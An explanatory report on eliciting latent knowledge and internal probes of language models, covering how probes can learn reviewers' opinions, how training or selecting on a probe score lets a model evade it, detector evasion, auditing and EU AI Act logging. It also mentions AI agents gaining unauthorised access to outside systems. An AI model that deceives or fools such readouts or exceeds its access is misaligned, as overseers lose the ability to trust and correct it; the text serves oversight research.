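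Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem into mathematics. They call an answer truthful if it matches reality, and honest if it is the one the system itself considers most probable:

honest answer = the y with the highest P(Y = y | what the system observes)

Here Y is the fact in question, and P is the probability according to the system's own model of the world, so an honest system can be wrong.

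One of their examples is a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. On ordinary code, predicting whether the code is correct gives the same results as predicting what the engineer would say. The two differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about systems that perform as well as possible under any change of conditions. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every such system will reproduce the engineer's judgements. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that imitates the engineer. This second result applies to any training method that does not favor one equally capable system over another.

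The proofs cover feedback that depends only on what a system does, so they don't rule out methods that use internal states. But fitting a probe to human labels leaves the same ambiguity. Suppose one probe detects bugs and another detects bugs that an engineer would notice. If the engineer labelled 1,000 training programs correctly, both probes can be right on all of them. Given 100 new programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, only the first probe would flag them. If the engineer had missed 20 such bugs in the training set, the second probe would fit the labels better than the first.

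Reading from an earlier layer doesn't necessarily solve this. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for solutions to ELK and received 197 proposals. Some restricted which internal values the reporter could read, because a direct translator was thought to need the AI's intermediate results about the room, while a human simulator needs information about what the camera shows. ARC objected that predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer internal values than determining what is true, so a reporter limited to few values may still imitate the person.

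Other proposals rewarded reporters whose answers changed when the AI's internal state changed, because the direct translator, unlike the human simulator, distinguishes the two rooms in the table. But a reporter could also earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among possibilities that a person would find plausible.

ARC looks for methods that work even in the worst case, a stricter standard than most engineers use. Practical results are more encouraging. For example, the probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on easy questions still worked fairly well on hard ones. But the researchers knew the right answers to the hard questions, and an overseer who most needs a readout would not.

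An operator can partly test whether a probe has learned the truth or only its reviewers' opinions. The operator trains the probe on answers that reviewers labelled quickly, then has experts establish the truth for a sample of them. If the probe agrees with the experts where they differ from the quick labels, it has probably learned more than the reviewers' opinions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a related idea to the model itself. It trains the model under oversight of varying quality and aims to draw out, in deployment, what the model knows about an ideal evaluator's judgement. Neither approach can directly check answers to questions that no expert can settle.

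### Observing a readout and training on it

Even a readout that tracks the truth today may stop doing so if developers train the model to satisfy it. Suppose a developer adds a probe's score to the reward that guides training:

reward = task score + λ × probe score

The number λ sets how much the probe's score counts toward the total reward, and training changes the model in whatever way raises that total. The model can raise its probe score by giving more true answers or by developing internal states that the probe wrongly scores as true, and the reward is the same in both cases. After enough training, a high score may no longer be evidence that the model's answers are true.

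If overseers only observe the probe's score and don't use it in training, training doesn't push the model to satisfy the probe. The probe should then stay informative for longer, although it can still fail on unfamiliar questions or after the model is updated.

Selecting answers falls between observing and training. Suppose a probe wrongly accepts 5 percent of false answers, and a system keeps sampling until the probe accepts one. If the model can give only false answers to a question, and the probe's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n answers passes is:

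1 − 0.95^n

If the probe's errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 5 percent for one answer, 40 percent for ten and 99.4 percent for a hundred. Searching through more answers is more likely to turn up one of the probe's mistakes, even though the model hasn't changed. In practice the errors would be correlated, so the chance would probably rise more slowly.

A developer can also unintentionally turn a probe meant for observation into a training signal. If a system replaces answers that the probe rejects, and the developer trains the next model on the replacements, that model learns from the probe's judgements. The same happens more slowly if the developer keeps changing the training method until the probe stops raising alarms.

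There is still a serious case for training on internal signals. Ordinary training already rewards answers that people find convincing, so training without the readout isn't neutral. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest system, and they suggest feedback from interpretability methods as a direction for future work. Training with an accurate readout could penalise a false answer that a human judge would have accepted. If overseers only monitor the readout, it may remain a reliable warning while the model continues to mislead people.

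*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training a model with a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector. The paper concludes that such training is safest with a highly accurate detector and a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can be trained to defeat a readout of its knowledge, and recommends using the readout alongside other checks in an audit.

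A developer who trains on a readout needs separate evidence that the model has become more honest. One option is to test the model with a second readout, built from different examples and never used to reward answers, choose training data or pick between versions of the model. But both readouts use the same internal states, so they may fail together. Questions with independently established answers are a better final test, where they exist.

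### When the output and the readout disagree

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to assess applications. For one applicant, the final output is "eligible", but a probe on an intermediate layer gives "not eligible" a score of 0.93.

The model's developer has probably tested its final output, and whoever built the probe has tested its scores on labelled cases. But nobody may have tested the two together, with the probe able to overrule the model. An office that lets the probe do this has changed the product and should take responsibility for testing the combined system, including its refusals at every layer from which answers are read.

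The applicant and the caseworker normally see only one answer. If the system replaces "eligible" without telling them, neither can know that this was the model's original output. If the office uses the internal readout for auditing instead, it can mark the case as disputed and send it to someone who can look at the file. That person needs the authority to reject either answer, and enough time to do more than approve the one the system recommends.

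A useful record of the disagreement would include:

- the prompt, the model version and the settings;
- the final output before any change;
- the readout's version, layer, score and cut-off;
- what the system did next and what the user saw;
- who approved or reversed the change, and why;
- the right answer, if it later became known.

The last item lets the office count how many answers the readout fixes and how many it breaks in real use, which is the only way to tell whether the readout is still helping.

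Saving the internal states is rarely practical. A small model with 24 layers and 1,536 numbers per state produces about 74 megabytes for a 1,000-token reply, at two bytes per number, while the text takes up a few kilobytes. Internal states can also contain private details from the prompt that the reply never mentions. If the office keeps the text and records the exact model version and settings, an investigator can usually recompute the states later and apply a better readout to them, but only if the developer still has that version of the model.

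Such records matter more as systems act with less supervision. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability. They describe several incidents in 2026 in which companies' AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Investigators could use an internal readout to help understand such an incident, but not to determine who should have prevented it.

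Explaining a changed answer is harder than recording it. A probe score of 0.93 supports, at most, a statement such as "the model's internal state resembled those in cases where the applicant was not eligible", which does not justify refusing someone money. The caseworker would have to find a reason in the application, such as an income above the legal limit, and give that to the applicant. Without such a reason, the score alone should not change the decision.

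The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is relevant to this example because it treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies and public bodies responsible must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on that output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

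The EU AI Act doesn't specifically require a record of intermediate readouts. But if a readout changed the answer, a log without it would omit the deciding step, and an explanation that mentioned only the final answer would be misleading. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so operators have to check which duties already apply.

### What outside auditors can do

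An outside auditor usually has less access than the developer. The information an auditor can recover at each level of access depends on the task and the model, but the available methods differ predictably between levels.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Repeat questions in other words, remove suspect context, ask for a probability | Information that the model doesn't express |
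| Output probabilities | Also measure margins and find badly placed cut-offs | Information that doesn't reach the final scores |
| Internal states | Also fit probes, use lenses and test interventions | Information that the readout doesn't detect |

Overseers can learn a lot about a strong model from its text alone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs about uncertain events from many of their responses, then tested how well a model's answer to a single request for a probability could stand in for the inferred belief. For the best models, that one answer recovered over 90 percent of the inferred belief's power to predict their other responses. It recovered much less for weak models.

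This is good news for an auditor who can only send questions to a commercial service. But the study inferred beliefs from what the models did, so it can't show whether they also had information that never affected their responses. The study is also weaker evidence about a model that has a reason to misreport its probabilities.

An auditor with a copy of the model has more options. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied Chinese models that give false answers on censored subjects. The researchers asked models to judge their own replies, which requires only their text output. They also fine-tuned models to be more honest, which requires being able to retrain them, and trained probes on internal states. Censored subjects suit this kind of audit because outsiders can often find out the truth.

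Lies may be easier for auditors to detect in more capable models, whatever level of access the auditors have. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors that need different levels of access, and all four were more accurate on prompted lies when the models were more capable, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The detectors did much worse on trained lies, so the same improvement may not appear in a real audit.

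For a closed model, the developer could run an auditor's probe on its own computers and return only the scores. This would protect the model's weights, but the auditor would have to trust that the developer had used the right model and reported every result. The auditor could catch some mistakes by including test cases whose results it already knows. A developer that has the probe could also train the model against it, deliberately or not. An auditor may therefore want to run the final check in a secure facility, with a probe that the developer hasn't seen.

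*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor and colleagues, recommends that developers track and report changes that affect oversight, and design systems so that overseers keep the access they need. Europe has part of such a reporting system. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI file reports on monitorability with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

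The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other suitable technical means, including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover internal states, although it doesn't name them. But the power belongs to the Commission, so an auditor it hasn't appointed still needs the developer's permission to examine the internal states of a closed model.
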